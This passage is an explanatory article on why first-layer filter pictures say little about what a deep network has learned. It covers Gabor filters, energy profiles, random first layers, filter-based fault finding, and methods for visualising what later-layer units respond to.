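# How to evaluate what a deep network has learned in all its layers, not only its first-layer filters

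## What are first-layer filters, and why were networks judged by them?

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the object in it, by passing numbers through a series of layers. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, determines what each layer does by adjusting the network's weights, often millions or more, until the outputs fit a set of examples or meet some other numerical goal. A test score measures how often the outputs are right, but not what each layer has learned to respond to. Researchers have several ways to study what layers have learned, and the simplest is to look only at the first layer.

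A first-layer filter is the set of weights that connect the input to one unit in the network's first layer. When the input is an image, the filter has one weight per pixel, so it can be drawn as a small image. In networks trained on photographs, many filters look like short striped patches, and a unit with such a filter responds to edges of one orientation. For years researchers took these patches as a sign that a model had learned something sensible, and their absence as a sign that something had gone wrong.

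### Layers, units and weights

The standard formula for one layer is

h = f(Wx + b).

Here x is the input written as a list of numbers, such as the 784 pixel values of a 28 × 28 grey image. W is a table of weights with one row for each unit in the layer, b holds one constant per unit (the bias), and f is a fixed nonlinear function applied to each number separately. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) used the sigmoid, f(a) = 1/(1 + exp(−a)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A unit, or neuron, is one entry of h, and its activation is the value of that entry for a given input. The whole vector h is the layer's representation of the input. The second layer applies the same formula with new weights to the first layer's output h₁, giving h₂ = f(W₂h₁ + b₂), and each later layer does the same with the output of the layer before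 it.

A unit's receptive field is the part of the input that can affect its activation. In the formula above, every unit has a weight for every pixel, so its receptive field is the whole image. A convolutional network slides small blocks of weights, called kernels, across the image. Each kernel produces a map of responses called a channel, which people usually count as a single unit. Receptive fields start small and widen with depth. After two successive layers of 3 × 3 kernels, for instance, the receptive field is 5 × 5 pixels.

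An autoencoder consists of an encoder h and a decoder g, trained to make g(h(x)) close to x, so the code h(x) has to keep the information needed to reconstruct the input. A deep belief network is a stack of restricted Boltzmann machines (RBMs), which are probability models that link a layer of visible units to a layer of hidden units. Each RBM after the first learns from the hidden activations of the one below it. A transformer, the design behind current large language models, holds one vector for each piece of its input. Every layer reads those vectors and adds its output to them, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream.

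The first input to the residual stream depends on the kind of data. An image transformer cuts the picture into square patches and multiplies the pixels of each patch by a weight matrix, which is called patch projection. The weights from a patch's pixels to one entry of the resulting vector are a first-layer filter in the ordinary sense. A language model starts from a token embedding, a table with one learned vector for each word or word fragment. Because these vectors aren't computed from pixels, a language model has no filter pictures to judge.

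### Why the drawing works only for the first layer

Before f acts, a first-layer unit with weights w and bias b has the value w·x + b: multiply each pixel by its weight, add up the products, add the bias. The sigmoid always rises as its argument rises, so the input that makes this sum largest also makes the activation largest. Multiplying every pixel by ten multiplies w·x by ten, which means that the question "which input does this unit respond to most?" has no answer until someone limits the size of the input. Fix its length, ‖x‖ = ρ, where the length is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. Then

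w·x = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ = ρ ‖w‖ cos θ,

with θ the angle between the two vectors. The cosine can be no larger than 1, and it reaches 1 exactly when x points in the same direction as w. The best input is therefore

x* = ρ w / ‖w‖,

the filter itself, rescaled.

We can check this with a two-pixel image. Suppose w = (3, −4), inputs have length 1, and pixel values are measured from mid-grey so that they can be negative. The input (1, 0) gives 3 and the input (0, −1) gives 4, but (0.6, −0.8), which is w divided by its length of 5, gives 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. Every other input of length 1 gives less than 5. UFLDL's *Visualizing a Trained Autoencoder*, a page from Stanford's online tutorial on unsupervised feature learning, leaves the general proof as an exercise, using 100-pixel images.

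The drawing therefore shows both how the unit weights each pixel and which input pattern it responds to most strongly. White usually stands for positive weights, black for negative ones and grey for zero. A kernel over a colour image has separate red, green and blue weights, so its drawing is a patch of colour.

A second-layer unit offers nothing comparable. Its row of W₂ has one weight for each hidden unit in the first layer, and hidden units have no natural arrangement in a picture. If f did nothing, the two layers would collapse into one: the product W₂W₁ would again have a weight for every pixel, and its rows would make perfectly good drawings. The nonlinearity rules this out. Write v for the second-layer unit's weights and s = sigmoid(W₁x + b₁) for the first layer's activations. The rate at which the unit's summed input changes with each pixel is

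vᵀ diag(s(1 − s)) W₁,

essentially the expression that Erhan and colleagues derived. It contains s, and s depends on the image. So the unit has, in effect, a different filter for every image, and no single drawing of its weights can stand for all of them.

In one network described in *Unsupervised learning of features and object boundaries from local prediction* (2022), the first convolution learned weights that hardly varied across space, so it did little more than mix the colour channels. As a result, the next convolution's filters were still recognisable as oriented patterns, although in false colour.

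### Gabor filters and the visual cortex

Researchers expected edges because of findings in neuroscience. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in cats and found that cells early in the visual system responded strongly to specific patterns of light, such as bars at a precise orientation, and hardly at all to anything else. Many of these cells are in V1, the primary visual cortex, which is the first area of the brain to do substantial processing of the image. Physiologists call some of them simple cells because their activity is roughly a weighted sum of the light falling on a small receptive field, which has the same form as w·x.

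Nobody can read the weights off a living neuron. Experimenters show the animal many images of random noise, record the response to each, and fit a linear model to the results, a procedure called reverse correlation. According to Bengio, Courville and Goodfellow, in *Deep learning*, the standard textbook of 2016, the weights recovered for most V1 cells follow a Gabor function. At image position (u, v) its value is

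w(u, v) = α exp(−β₁u′² − β₂v′²) cos(ku′ + φ),

where

u′ = (u − u₀) cos τ + (v − v₀) sin τ,
v′ = −(u − u₀) sin τ + (v − v₀) cos τ.

The last two lines only move the origin to the centre of the receptive field, (u₀, v₀), and rotate the axes by the angle τ. The cosine produces parallel light and dark stripes, where k sets how close together they are and φ sets where they start. The exponential is a bell-shaped window that fades the stripes out away from the centre, at rates β₁ and β₂ along the two axes, and α scales the whole function. A unit with these weights responds most when light falls on the positive stripes and darkness on the negative ones, so it responds strongly to an edge of the right orientation, position and width.

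Bengio and colleagues call this account of V1 a cartoon. They cite a model of V1 that needs several quadratic filters for each neuron, and they doubt that the division between simple cells and the more nonlinear "complex" cells is real. Machine-learning papers that describe learned filters as similar to V1 have mostly compared them with this simplified account.

### From a theory of the brain to a test of networks

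In 1996 the striped filters were a result that people had been trying and failing to get. Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, wrote that earlier learning algorithms had not produced a full set of filters that were localised, oriented and selective for structure at one spatial scale, as simple cells are. Their proposal was that the brain uses a sparse code, in which a few active elements out of a large stock describe any given image. They modelled an image patch I as a sum of learned patterns φᵢ with coefficients aᵢ, and minimised

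E = Σ (I − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ),

where the outer sum in the first term runs over pixels. That term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises codes that spread activity over many coefficients; S(x) = log(1 + x²) was one of several choices that gave much the same result. For each patch the algorithm first found the best coefficients, then nudged the patterns to reduce the error that remained.

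They ran it with 192 patterns on 16 × 16 patches from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest, using about 400,000 presentations. Nearly all of the patterns came out as small oriented stripes, which matched simple cells fairly well but not exactly. Their average bandwidth, the range of stripe widths to which a pattern responds, was 1.1 octaves, against about 1.5 for simple cells, and they were on average 1.3 times as long as wide, against about 2. Principal components analysis, which looks for uncorrelated directions of greatest variance, did far worse on the same kind of data. Its patterns spread across the whole patch, and most of them resembled no known cell. Comparing filters with cells could therefore distinguish between theories, at least between these two.

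Olshausen and Field used their drawings of learned filters as evidence about the brain and left the "highly nonlinear" cells at later stages of the visual pathway as an open problem. A decade later, researchers were using similar pictures to judge neural networks.

In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues showed that deep networks with dense connections, which nobody had known how to train efficiently, could be trained by building them one layer at a time. The procedure needs no labels. One trains a restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) on the images, freezes its weights, and trains a second RBM on the hidden activations the first produces from those images. More layers can be added the same way. Other groups soon did the same with autoencoders. Because the first layer is finished before the second exists, it was natural to inspect it before going on.

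Pictures of first-layer filters became standard in research on deep networks. In 2009, Erhan and colleagues described them as common in the literature, with stroke detectors appearing when networks were trained on handwritten digits and Gabor-like edge detectors when they were trained on patches of natural images. They thought more work was needed on analyzing the layers beyond the first. Students learned to expect the same kinds of filters. In UFLDL's *Exercise Sparse Autoencoder*, they trained a network on 8 × 8 patches from images supplied by Olshausen to show that the algorithm "discovers that edges are a good representation for natural images."

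Researchers continued to look at pictures of first-layer filters after layer-by-layer training fell out of use. AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the ImageNet object-recognition contest in 2012, learned from labelled photographs with all its layers trained together. Its 96 first-layer kernels, each 11 × 11 pixels in three colours, are also mostly Gabor-like. *GaborNet* (2019) cites them as a reason to build Gabor filters into the first layer from the start. *Convergent Learning* (2015) describes oriented edge filters and blobs of colour as the usual outcome for networks trained on natural images. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues had already reported in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) that any other kind of first-layer filter made people suspect badly chosen settings or a software bug.

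### Why the habit was reasonable, and a caution

It is easy to be superior about this in hindsight. But the people training unsupervised models had little else to go on. A classifier has an error rate. An RBM assigns a probability to each joint setting of its visible units x and hidden units h,

p(x, h) = exp(−E(x, h)) / Z, with E(x, h) = −hᵀWx − cᵀx − bᵀh,

and the obvious score would be the probability it gives to images it has not seen. That requires Z, the sum of exp(−E) over every possible setting. With 784 binary pixels and 500 hidden units there are 2¹²⁸⁴ settings, and the best algebraic shortcut still leaves about 2⁵⁰⁰ terms. Larochelle (2012), in *Restricted Boltzmann machine*, a set of lecture slides, simply labels Z "intractable".

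Erhan and colleagues ran into this difficulty when choosing settings such as the learning rate. For digits, they picked the settings that gave the lowest classification error after further training with labels. For natural image patches, they said they had no objective criterion for comparing networks, so they used reconstruction error, which they acknowledged was only a proxy for what a stack of RBMs minimises. Looking at the filters was much easier, since it only requires reshaping each row of W into a square image. Filters that still resemble random noise suggest that training has not got far.

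Bengio and colleagues point out that an extremely wide variety of learning algorithms produce Gabor-like features when trained on natural images. They show two sets of features side by side, one from an unsupervised sparse-coding method and the other from the first layer of a convolutional network trained with labels, and both contain edge detectors. They explain that edges are an important part of the statistics of natural images, so many different approaches recover them. They conclude that learning edge detectors is not enough to identify one algorithm as the right model of the brain.

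Their warning concerns the brain, but it applies almost unchanged to judging a network's quality. If good and mediocre models alike learn edge detectors, finding them does little to show whether a model is good. According to the textbook, though, it "can certainly be a bad sign" if an algorithm trained on natural images learns no edge detector of any sort. This inference was the basis for suspecting bugs, but it also had a known exception. Erhan and colleagues had already trained a deep belief network whose Gabor-like features appeared only in the second layer.

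## What do first-layer filters show, and what do they miss?

A drawing of a first-layer filter shows how one unit weights the input. It doesn't show what later layers do with that unit's activation, which can change the result completely. A network with two inputs and two first-layer units is enough to demonstrate this.

### One first layer, three functions

Let x₁ and x₂ each be 0 or 1, and let the two units be

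h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1).

The function max(0, a), known as a rectified linear unit or ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Here are three outputs that a second layer could compute from these two activations:

| x₁, x₂ | h₁ | h₂ (AND) | h₁ − h₂ (OR) | h₁ − 2h₂ (XOR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
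| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

AND is 1 when both inputs are 1, OR is 1 when at least one is, and XOR is 1 when exactly one is. The three networks that compute these functions have exactly the same first layer. Both of its units give each input a weight of 1, so each filter, drawn as a picture, is a pair of equally bright squares.

The drawings omit the second-layer weights, which are (0, 1) for AND, (1, −1) for OR and (1, −2) for XOR. They also omit the bias. The two first-layer units look identical but behave differently, because the bias of −1 in h₂ makes that unit respond only when both inputs are on. The drawings are most misleading for XOR, whose output falls back to 0 when the second input comes on, although neither filter contains a negative weight.

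Someone chose these weights by hand, of course. Erhan and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with networks that had learned from images.

### An unpromising first layer

Erhan and colleagues trained two networks, each with three hidden layers, on 100,000 patches of 12 × 12 pixels from Olshausen and Field's collection of natural images. One was a deep belief network, the stack of RBMs described earlier, and the other was a stacked denoising autoencoder. While the autoencoder trains, random noise overwrites some of each layer's input values, and the layer has to reconstruct the original values from the rest.

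The autoencoder's first-layer filters were Gabor-like, as people hoped, and looked sparse and low-frequency. The deep belief network's first-layer filters had none of these qualities. In 2009, that would have been a fair reason to change the network's settings and retrain it.

Erhan and colleagues then examined the second and third layers with activation maximisation, a search for the input that makes a chosen unit respond most strongly. In the deep belief network's second layer, they found a mixture of Gabor-like features and gratings, which are regular stripes. The autoencoder had units for more complicated patterns, such as corners, in its second and third layers. They concluded that they might have dismissed the RBM as a bad model of natural images from the first layer alone, but the three-layer network as a whole was learning "something quite interesting".

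Edge detectors can appear one layer late because second-layer units combine first-layer filters. The earlier formula for how a second-layer unit's summed input changes with each pixel was vᵀ diag(s(1 − s)) W₁. When the first-layer activations s are all near 0.5, the middle of the sigmoid's range, every s(1 − s) is close to 0.25. The unit's effective filter is then about 0.25 vᵀW₁, a weighted sum of the first-layer filters. If there are as many independent first-layer filters as pixels, any pattern, including a perfect Gabor filter, can be written as a weighted sum of them, whatever they look like individually.

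Erhan and colleagues judged the later layers by eye, just as others had judged first layers, and they did not show that this network's representations were useful for anything. Their example therefore shows that a first layer can give a poor idea of the layers above it, but not that the network was a good one.

RBMs can learn Gabor-like filters, as earlier work by Osindero and Hinton had shown, but in Erhan and colleagues' experiments the RBM with the lowest reconstruction error never had such filters. Choosing an RBM by the appearance of its filters would therefore have led to a different network than choosing by reconstruction error. They also noticed that different learning rates produced qualitatively different features, so the look of a first layer depends partly on a training setting, and not only on the type of model or the data.

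### Why trained first layers resemble one another

Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, replaced the judgement by eye with a number. They cut small patches from the training images and found the patches' principal components u₁, u₂ and so on. For natural images, each component is close to a pattern of stripes at one spatial frequency, meaning one spacing of the stripes. Given K first-layer filters w₁ to w_K, the energy profile is the list of values eᵢ defined by

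eᵢ² = (1/K) Σₖ (wₖ · uᵢ)².

A large eᵢ means that the filters, taken together, respond strongly to that frequency. Chowers and Weiss compared pairs of networks by correlating their energy profiles.

The profile was roughly flat before training, when the filters were random, and peaked at intermediate frequencies afterward. VGG11 is a standard convolutional design with eleven layers of weights. The profiles of VGG11 networks that differed only in their random starting weights correlated at 0.97 to 0.99. Between VGG11 and ResNet18, a different design, the correlation was still 0.80 to 0.92.

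They then trained VGG11 on random labels, so that two photographs of frogs might be labelled "truck" and "ship". A network can memorise such labels for its training images, but they don't help it classify new ones. Its energy profile still correlated with that of a network trained on the true labels at 0.90 on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), 0.91 on CIFAR-100 (the same with a hundred classes) and 0.96 on CelebA (faces of celebrities). By this measure, the two networks have almost the same first layer, although only the one trained on true labels can classify new images.

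Two first layers can have the same energy profile even if their filters look quite different, because the profile measures the layer's total sensitivity to each frequency and not the shape of each filter. Suppose one filter, a, detects vertical edges and another, b, detects horizontal ones. If we replace them with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, the sum of the two squared responses to any frequency component stays the same, so the profile doesn't change, but neither new filter looks like a or b.

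Why would random labels lead to the same profile? Chowers and Weiss worked out the mathematics for a much simpler network, with one layer of filters and no nonlinearity. Let λᵢ be the typical strength of component i in the image patches, η the learning rate and t the number of training steps. With a small enough learning rate, and apart from a remnant of the starting weights, they found that

eᵢ is proportional to (1 − (1 − ηλᵢ²)ᵗ) / λᵢ.

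The formula does not include the labels. With η = 0.001 and t = 1,000, it gives 0.10 for a strong component (λ = 10), 0.63 for a middling one (λ = 1), and 0.10 for a weak one (λ = 0.1). In photographs, low frequencies are strong and high frequencies are weak, so the profile peaks at middle frequencies.

For the strong component, (1 − ηλ²)ᵗ is already almost zero, which leaves a sensitivity of 1/λ, while the weak component has barely started to change. A filter bank with sensitivity 1/λ cancels the differences in strength between frequencies, an operation called whitening. Whitening also removes the correlation between the layer's responses at different places in the image. With unlimited training every component would reach 1/λ, but real training stops earlier, so the first layer whitens its input only partially.

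The derivation assumes that no single component is correlated with the labels. Chowers and Weiss checked this on CIFAR-10 and on ten classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that all the correlations were close to zero. The formula's predictions correlated with the profiles of ordinary nonlinear networks at about 0.9 or higher, though this slightly overstates the fit because they chose the best-fitting value of t. In a more convincing test, they sorted the CIFAR-10 images into ten new classes according to the strength of one component. The correlation between the profile learned from these labels and the profile learned from random ones fell to around zero. This suggests that the first layer can adapt to a task, but that ordinary object labels do little to make it adapt.

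Whitening explains the frequencies of first-layer filters but not their short, oriented stripes. *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (2025) compares AlexNet's first layer with independent component analysis, a simple algorithm that searches for directions in which the data departs from a bell-shaped distribution. The algorithm produces similar filters from patches of natural images, without labels or later layers. In deep convolutional networks, these striped filters, called Gabor filters, form at the same time as the first layer starts to pick out such directions.

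*Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters* (Hadji and Wildes, 2020) attributes these filters to convolution itself. When a kernel slides over a wave of a single frequency, the result is a wave of the same frequency, rescaled and shifted. Waves are therefore the natural units for describing any convolution, and a wave confined to a small window is a Gabor-like filter. As support, the paper cites work from 1986 in which a network trained on random noise, which had no edges in it, still developed oriented filters.

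It is hard to say how much each of these explanations contributes. This may not matter much for judging networks, because under any of the explanations a network could acquire Gabor-like filters without becoming good at recognising objects.

### Networks with random first layers

Chowers and Weiss also tested whether a network needs the learned profile. They fixed the first layer of several VGG networks at its random starting weights and trained only the later layers on CIFAR-10. In deep networks this barely changed accuracy on either the training images or new ones. The later layers apparently learned different weights that made up for the random filters.

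In one case a random first layer even helped. In *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Chen, Xie and He (2021) trained image transformers without labels using their method MoCo v3, which teaches a network to give similar outputs for two crops of the same photograph and different outputs for crops of different photographs. Training was unstable. The gradient, which determines how the weights change at each step, occasionally spiked, and the network's accuracy dipped. These spikes appeared first in the patch projection, the network's first layer, and reached the last layers tens of steps later.

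Leaving the patch projection at its random starting weights instead of training it raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.4, 0.6 and 1.7 percentage points at three successively higher learning rates, reaching 73.4% at the highest. The same change added between 0.6 and 1.3 points with three other methods of training without labels.

This result shows that the network could do without a trained first layer, not that random filters are better than learned ones. Chen and colleagues point out that freezing a layer only reduces the set of networks that training can reach, so the improvement must come from smoother optimisation. They also doubted that the first layer was the root cause of the instability, because training could still become unstable if the learning rate was high enough.

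The sizes of the layers help to explain why. A patch of 16 × 16 pixels in three colours contains 768 values, and the projection outputs 768. A random projection of that size should preserve the information in the patch, so later layers can still use it. The first layer of the VGG networks had more outputs than inputs, with 64 filters for the 27 values in a 3 × 3 colour patch. A random first layer with far fewer outputs than inputs would lose information, and neither experiment is evidence that a network could recover from that.

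Random filters can also do something useful in their own right. Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011), in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, studied a unit that slides a filter f over a square region x of the image, squares each response and adds up the squares:

p(x) = Σ (f ∗ x)²,

where ∗ stands for convolution and the sum runs over all positions. The second step is known as square pooling. They asked which input of length 1 makes p largest. To get an exact answer they let the filter wrap around the edges of the region, and the best input turned out to be a plain wave,

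x[m, s] = (√2/n) cos(2πmv/n + 2πsh/n + φ).

Here m and s are the pixel's row and column, n is the width of the region in pixels, and v and h are the vertical and horizontal frequencies at which f is strongest. The phase φ, which sets where the stripes begin, can take any value. (If the strongest component of f is uniform brightness, the best input is a uniform patch.)

The proof uses the fact that any filter is a sum of waves. Convolution multiplies the strength of each wave in the image by the strength of the same wave in the filter. Suppose a filter has strengths of 1, 2 and 3 at three frequencies. Squaring turns these into 1, 4 and 9, so an input of fixed norm gets the largest response when it consists entirely of the third wave. A random filter also has a strongest frequency, so its unit responds most to stripes of that frequency, wherever they start, even though the filter looks like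 noise when drawn. Without the wrap-around, the wave is no longer exactly the best input, but Saxe and colleagues proved that its response falls short of the maximum by at most a constant divided by n.

They then tested networks with random filters on image classification. On NORB, a set of photographs of toys, a network with 48 random filters and no feature learning classified 95.2% of the images correctly. An earlier convolutional network with trained filters had scored 94.4%, and the best method in their comparison scored 97.2%. On a greyscale version of CIFAR-10, the best of their eleven architectures scored 53.2% with random weights and 59.5% with trained ones, while a classifier working directly on the pixels scored 28.2%. Most of the improvement over raw pixels therefore came from the architecture, but training added about six points and improved every architecture they tried.

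Saxe and colleagues recommended reporting the score of the same architecture with random weights, its untrained baseline, so readers can see what learning has added. Their networks were shallow by present standards, and the NORB result is no reason to think that a deep network could work with random weights in all its layers, which is a much bigger change than freezing only the first.

*Convolutional Neural Networks Do Work with Pre-Defined Filters* (2024) gives evidence on the other side. It describes networks built around a small fixed set of filters. On Flowers102, a set of photographs of 102 kinds of flower, a network with 16 random filters reached 74.0% accuracy when the filters were fixed and 74.5% when training could adjust them. Starting from edge filters instead gave 80.1%, about the same as keeping the edge filters fixed. Training therefore did not close the gap of about six points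 between random and edge filters. This differs from Chowers and Weiss's result, probably because this design uses its predefined filters in several modules and not only at the input, which leaves the later layers less able to compensate.

### Faults that Zeiler and Fergus found by looking

The best argument for looking at filters comes from Zeiler and Fergus (2013), who found two problems in AlexNet in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. Its first-layer filters were mostly very fine or very coarse patterns, with little in between, and its second layer showed aliasing, a distortion that arises when a layer samples an image at points too far apart.

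AlexNet moved its first-layer kernels four pixels at a time (a stride of four). Stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, sampled at every fourth pixel, give the same sequence of values as stripes that repeat every 20 pixels, so later layers cannot distinguish them. With a stride of two, the sequences differ.

Zeiler and Fergus reduced the first-layer kernels from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7 pixels and the stride from four to two. The new filters were more distinctive, fewer of them were "dead", and the aliasing disappeared. The new network left the correct answer out of its top five predictions for 16.5% of the ImageNet validation images, compared with 18.1% for their reproduction of AlexNet. The changes to the first layer may not account for all of the improvement, because Zeiler and Fergus also replaced the sparse connections in layers three to five with dense ones and did not report results for each change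 separately.

Zeiler and Fergus found another fault during training, in which a few first-layer filters grew until they dominated the rest. To fix this, they measured each filter's root-mean-square weight after updates and scaled the filter back whenever the value exceeded 0.1. They called this step crucial, especially for the first layer.

So looking at filters can lead to a better network, but even here it took more than the first layer. The missing middle frequencies were visible in AlexNet's first-layer filters, but the aliasing showed up in pictures of its second layer. Zeiler and Fergus made those pictures with a deconvolutional network, a method for projecting a later unit's activation back onto the pixels.

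### Raw filters in deeper layers

Some researchers have tried to read the weights of later layers directly. This is difficult in an ordinary convolutional layer because each unit has a separate kernel for every channel in the layer below, often hundreds, and adds up the results. Many recent networks instead use depthwise convolution, which applies a single kernel to each channel, and mix the channels in a separate step.

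Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Unseen*, collected more than a million 5 × 5 depthwise kernels and more than a million 7 × 7 ones from published networks. They trained an autoencoder to compress each kernel into one number and looked at which shapes it could reproduce. A few shapes recurred at every depth. Some were a spot surrounded by a ring of the opposite sign, and others resembled edges and bars. In the smallest listed version of ConvNeXt V2, a modern convolutional network, about 97% of the kernels were close to one of these shapes.

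Babaiee and colleagues also reported that more accurate networks generally had more kernels of these kinds, though their figures support this only loosely. ConvMixer fits the trend, with the lowest accuracy in their summary (80.1% on ImageNet) and only 57% of its kernels in the recurring groups. But a very large ConvNeXt V2 had a smaller share of its kernels in these groups than the small version (82% against 97%), even though it was more accurate (86.3% against 83.0%).

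Some researchers have seen no structure in the kernels of ordinary convolutional networks, such as VGG and ResNet, after the early layers. Hadji and Wildes concluded the opposite after fitting a Gabor-like function to every kernel in AlexNet, ResNet50 and VGG16. They reported good fits in all layers, with a median error in AlexNet below 0.04 in the first layer and below 0.02 in the later ones. These fits may be weak evidence of structure, because many of the deeper kernels in these networks are only 3 × 3, and a striped pattern with adjustable direction, spacing and width can match nine numbers fairly well even when they have little pattern.

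Even a perfectly clear deep kernel shows only how a unit combines neighbouring positions in a channel below, not what that channel responds to. If the channel detects dogs' faces, a spot-shaped kernel on top of it does not detect spots.

The kernels may also contain little that is specific to one network. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) reports that ConvNeXt networks performed almost as well after idealised mathematical filters replaced their learned depthwise ones. If standard filters work at every depth, most of what such a network has learned is probably in the weights that mix the channels, which cannot be drawn as pictures.

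### What a filter picture can diagnose

In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) describe an experiment that allows a direct comparison of first-layer filters with behaviour. They trained networks on ordinary photographs to imitate the outputs of a teacher network, which had been trained on recordings from event cameras. Event cameras record only changes in brightness, so they pick up outlines well.

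The network that learned only from the teacher had the smoothest first-layer filters, including clear Gabor-like ones. A network trained in the usual way on labelled photographs had noisier filters but classified 73.9% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly, compared with 53.5% for the network with the smooth filters. The smooth filters did not cause the lower score, since the teacher was right only 48.4% of the time on its own recordings. Anyone choosing between the two networks by their first layers would probably have picked the less accurate one.

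Kihara and colleagues also trained a network on a mixture of true labels and the teacher's outputs. Removing the colour from the test photographs lowered its accuracy by 5.1 points, compared with 11.5 for the usual network. But its first-layer filters had about the same average smoothness and the same correlation between colours as the usual network's. Although some individual filters looked different, the averages gave little sign that this network relied less on colour.

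Comparing the first layer with real brains doesn't obviously work better than comparing it with Gabor filters. Leutenegger (2026), in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, measured how closely the first layers of small networks matched scans of V1 in three people. A network with random weights, which scored 10.0% on CIFAR-10 (chance level), matched V1 better than a trained network that scored 75.0%. In a later revision note, Leutenegger warns that this ranking depends on the method of analysis. It reverses if one first puts all the units' activations on a common scale, but holds if one compares activations by Euclidean distance, so the measure is little help in judging which network is better. The match was also very weak, and a single brightness value for each image did as well as the random network.

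First-layer pictures are more useful for finding specific faults. Flat filters are a warning sign, as is leftover noise. When Hadji and Wildes looked at the kernels that fitted their function worst, some were almost constant, apparently because learning had failed. A few oversized filters suggest a problem with the scale of the weights, and a missing range of frequencies suggests the wrong kernel size. In each case, one can make a specific change and check whether the test error improves, as Zeiler and Fergus did.

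None of these signs is conclusive by itself. A first layer frozen on purpose also looks like noise, and the networks of Chowers and Weiss and of Chen and colleagues worked well with one. A network therefore does not need clean filters, at least when its first layer keeps enough information and its later layers are free to adapt. There may also be no single correct appearance. Nordström et al. (2025) remark in *Quick ViTs* that the patch filters of DINOv2 and DeiT III, two successful image transformers trained by different methods, look qualitatively different.

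Clean first-layer filters are also not enough to show that a network has learned well. Independent component analysis produces them with no later layers at all, and a network trained on random labels develops the usual first-layer sensitivity to frequency while learning nothing about objects. The second layer therefore needs examining even when the first looks right. If the first layer looks wrong, it makes sense to check the learning rate, kernel size and stride, and then to examine the second layer before giving up on the network.

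## How can one see what a unit in a later layer responds to?

The weights of a later unit don't form a picture, so researchers look for inputs that activate the unit strongly. They can pick real inputs from a dataset or use the network to construct artificial ones. Both methods depend on assumptions that affect what the resulting picture shows.

The XOR network described earlier is a good test because we can work out the right answer by hand. Its output is h₁ − 2h₂ = max(0, s) − 2 max(0, s − 1), where s = x₁ + x₂. Suppose the two pixels can take any values, including negative ones, as long as the input has length 1. The output is 0 when s is negative, s when s is between 0 and 1, and 2 − s when s is greater than 1, so its maximum is 1, at s = 1. Only two inputs of length 1 have that sum, (1, 0) and (0, 1), so a good picture of this unit would show both.

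### Real inputs

The simplest method is to run the network on a large dataset, record the unit's activation for each input, and display the inputs with the highest values, often the top nine. For a channel in a convolutional network, one usually crops each image to the receptive field where the response was strongest. This method works for any network and needs no gradients, but it relies on the dataset containing the inputs that matter and on a person being able to see what the top ones have in common.

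People often can't tell what a unit responds to from the images that activate it. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, give the example of a unit activated by a photograph of a bird on a branch, which could be responding to the bird or to the branch. Zeiler and Fergus found a channel in the fifth layer of their network that responded to grass in the background, though the nine image patches that activated it most seemed to have little in common.

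The top nine images can also leave out part of what a unit responds to. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) presents software that displays every activation in a layer while the network processes a picture or a webcam stream. One fifth-layer channel responded most strongly to dogs' faces, and its top nine images contained no flowers, but the live display showed that it also responded to flowers printed on a blanket.

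### Adding up lower-layer filters

Lee, Ekanadham and Ng (2007), in *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2*, drew each second-layer unit by adding up the first-layer filters, each multiplied by the unit's weight for it. If the weights are v₁, v₂ and so on, and the filters are w₁, w₂ and so on, the picture is

v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + …

One study trained a deep belief network on 14 × 14 patches of natural images, with a penalty that kept most hidden units inactive most of the time. It showed each second-layer unit as a weighted sum of first-layer filters, and these sums looked like long contours, corners and junctions of edges. The method suited this network because most second-layer weights were close to zero, so a few filters dominated each sum.

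The method is fast, but it ignores the nonlinearity between the layers. In the XOR network, the sum is (1, 1) − 2(1, 1) = (−1, −1). For an input in that direction, both first-layer units are off and the output is 0, the lowest value it can take. The sum is misleading because it applies h₂'s weight of −2 to every input, although h₂ is active only when s is above 1.

Erhan and colleagues tried the method on a network trained on handwritten digits. For each unit, they kept the 100 most strongly connected filters, a number they chose by eye. The sums of these filters seemed to show only parts of the patterns that activation maximisation found.

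Lee and colleagues got better evidence than the drawings by showing their network pairs of lines that met at different angles and measuring the second-layer activations, which include the effect of the nonlinearity. About 17% of the units responded most to an angle between 60 and 120 degrees, compared with 2% in a network trained without the sparsity penalty. Physiologists had reported 22% for neurons in V2, the visual area after V1.

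### Clamping a unit and sampling

A deep belief network is a probability model, so it can generate images, and Erhan and colleagues used this to examine single units. They fixed ("clamped") the chosen unit at 1 and left all the other units free. They then alternated between sampling the layer below given the unit's layer and sampling the unit's layer given the layer below. Every 100 rounds, they continued sampling downward, layer by layer, to produce an image. These images are samples from p(x | h = 1), the distribution of inputs given that the unit is on, and can be displayed individually or averaged.

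This method only works for generative models, so it can't be used on an ordinary classifier. It also requires the sampling to move freely among all the kinds of image that fit the clamped unit, but in practice the sampling sometimes gets stuck on one kind.

Bayes' rule shows how these samples relate to the inputs that activate the unit most:

p(h = 1 | x) = p(x | h = 1) p(h = 1) / p(x).

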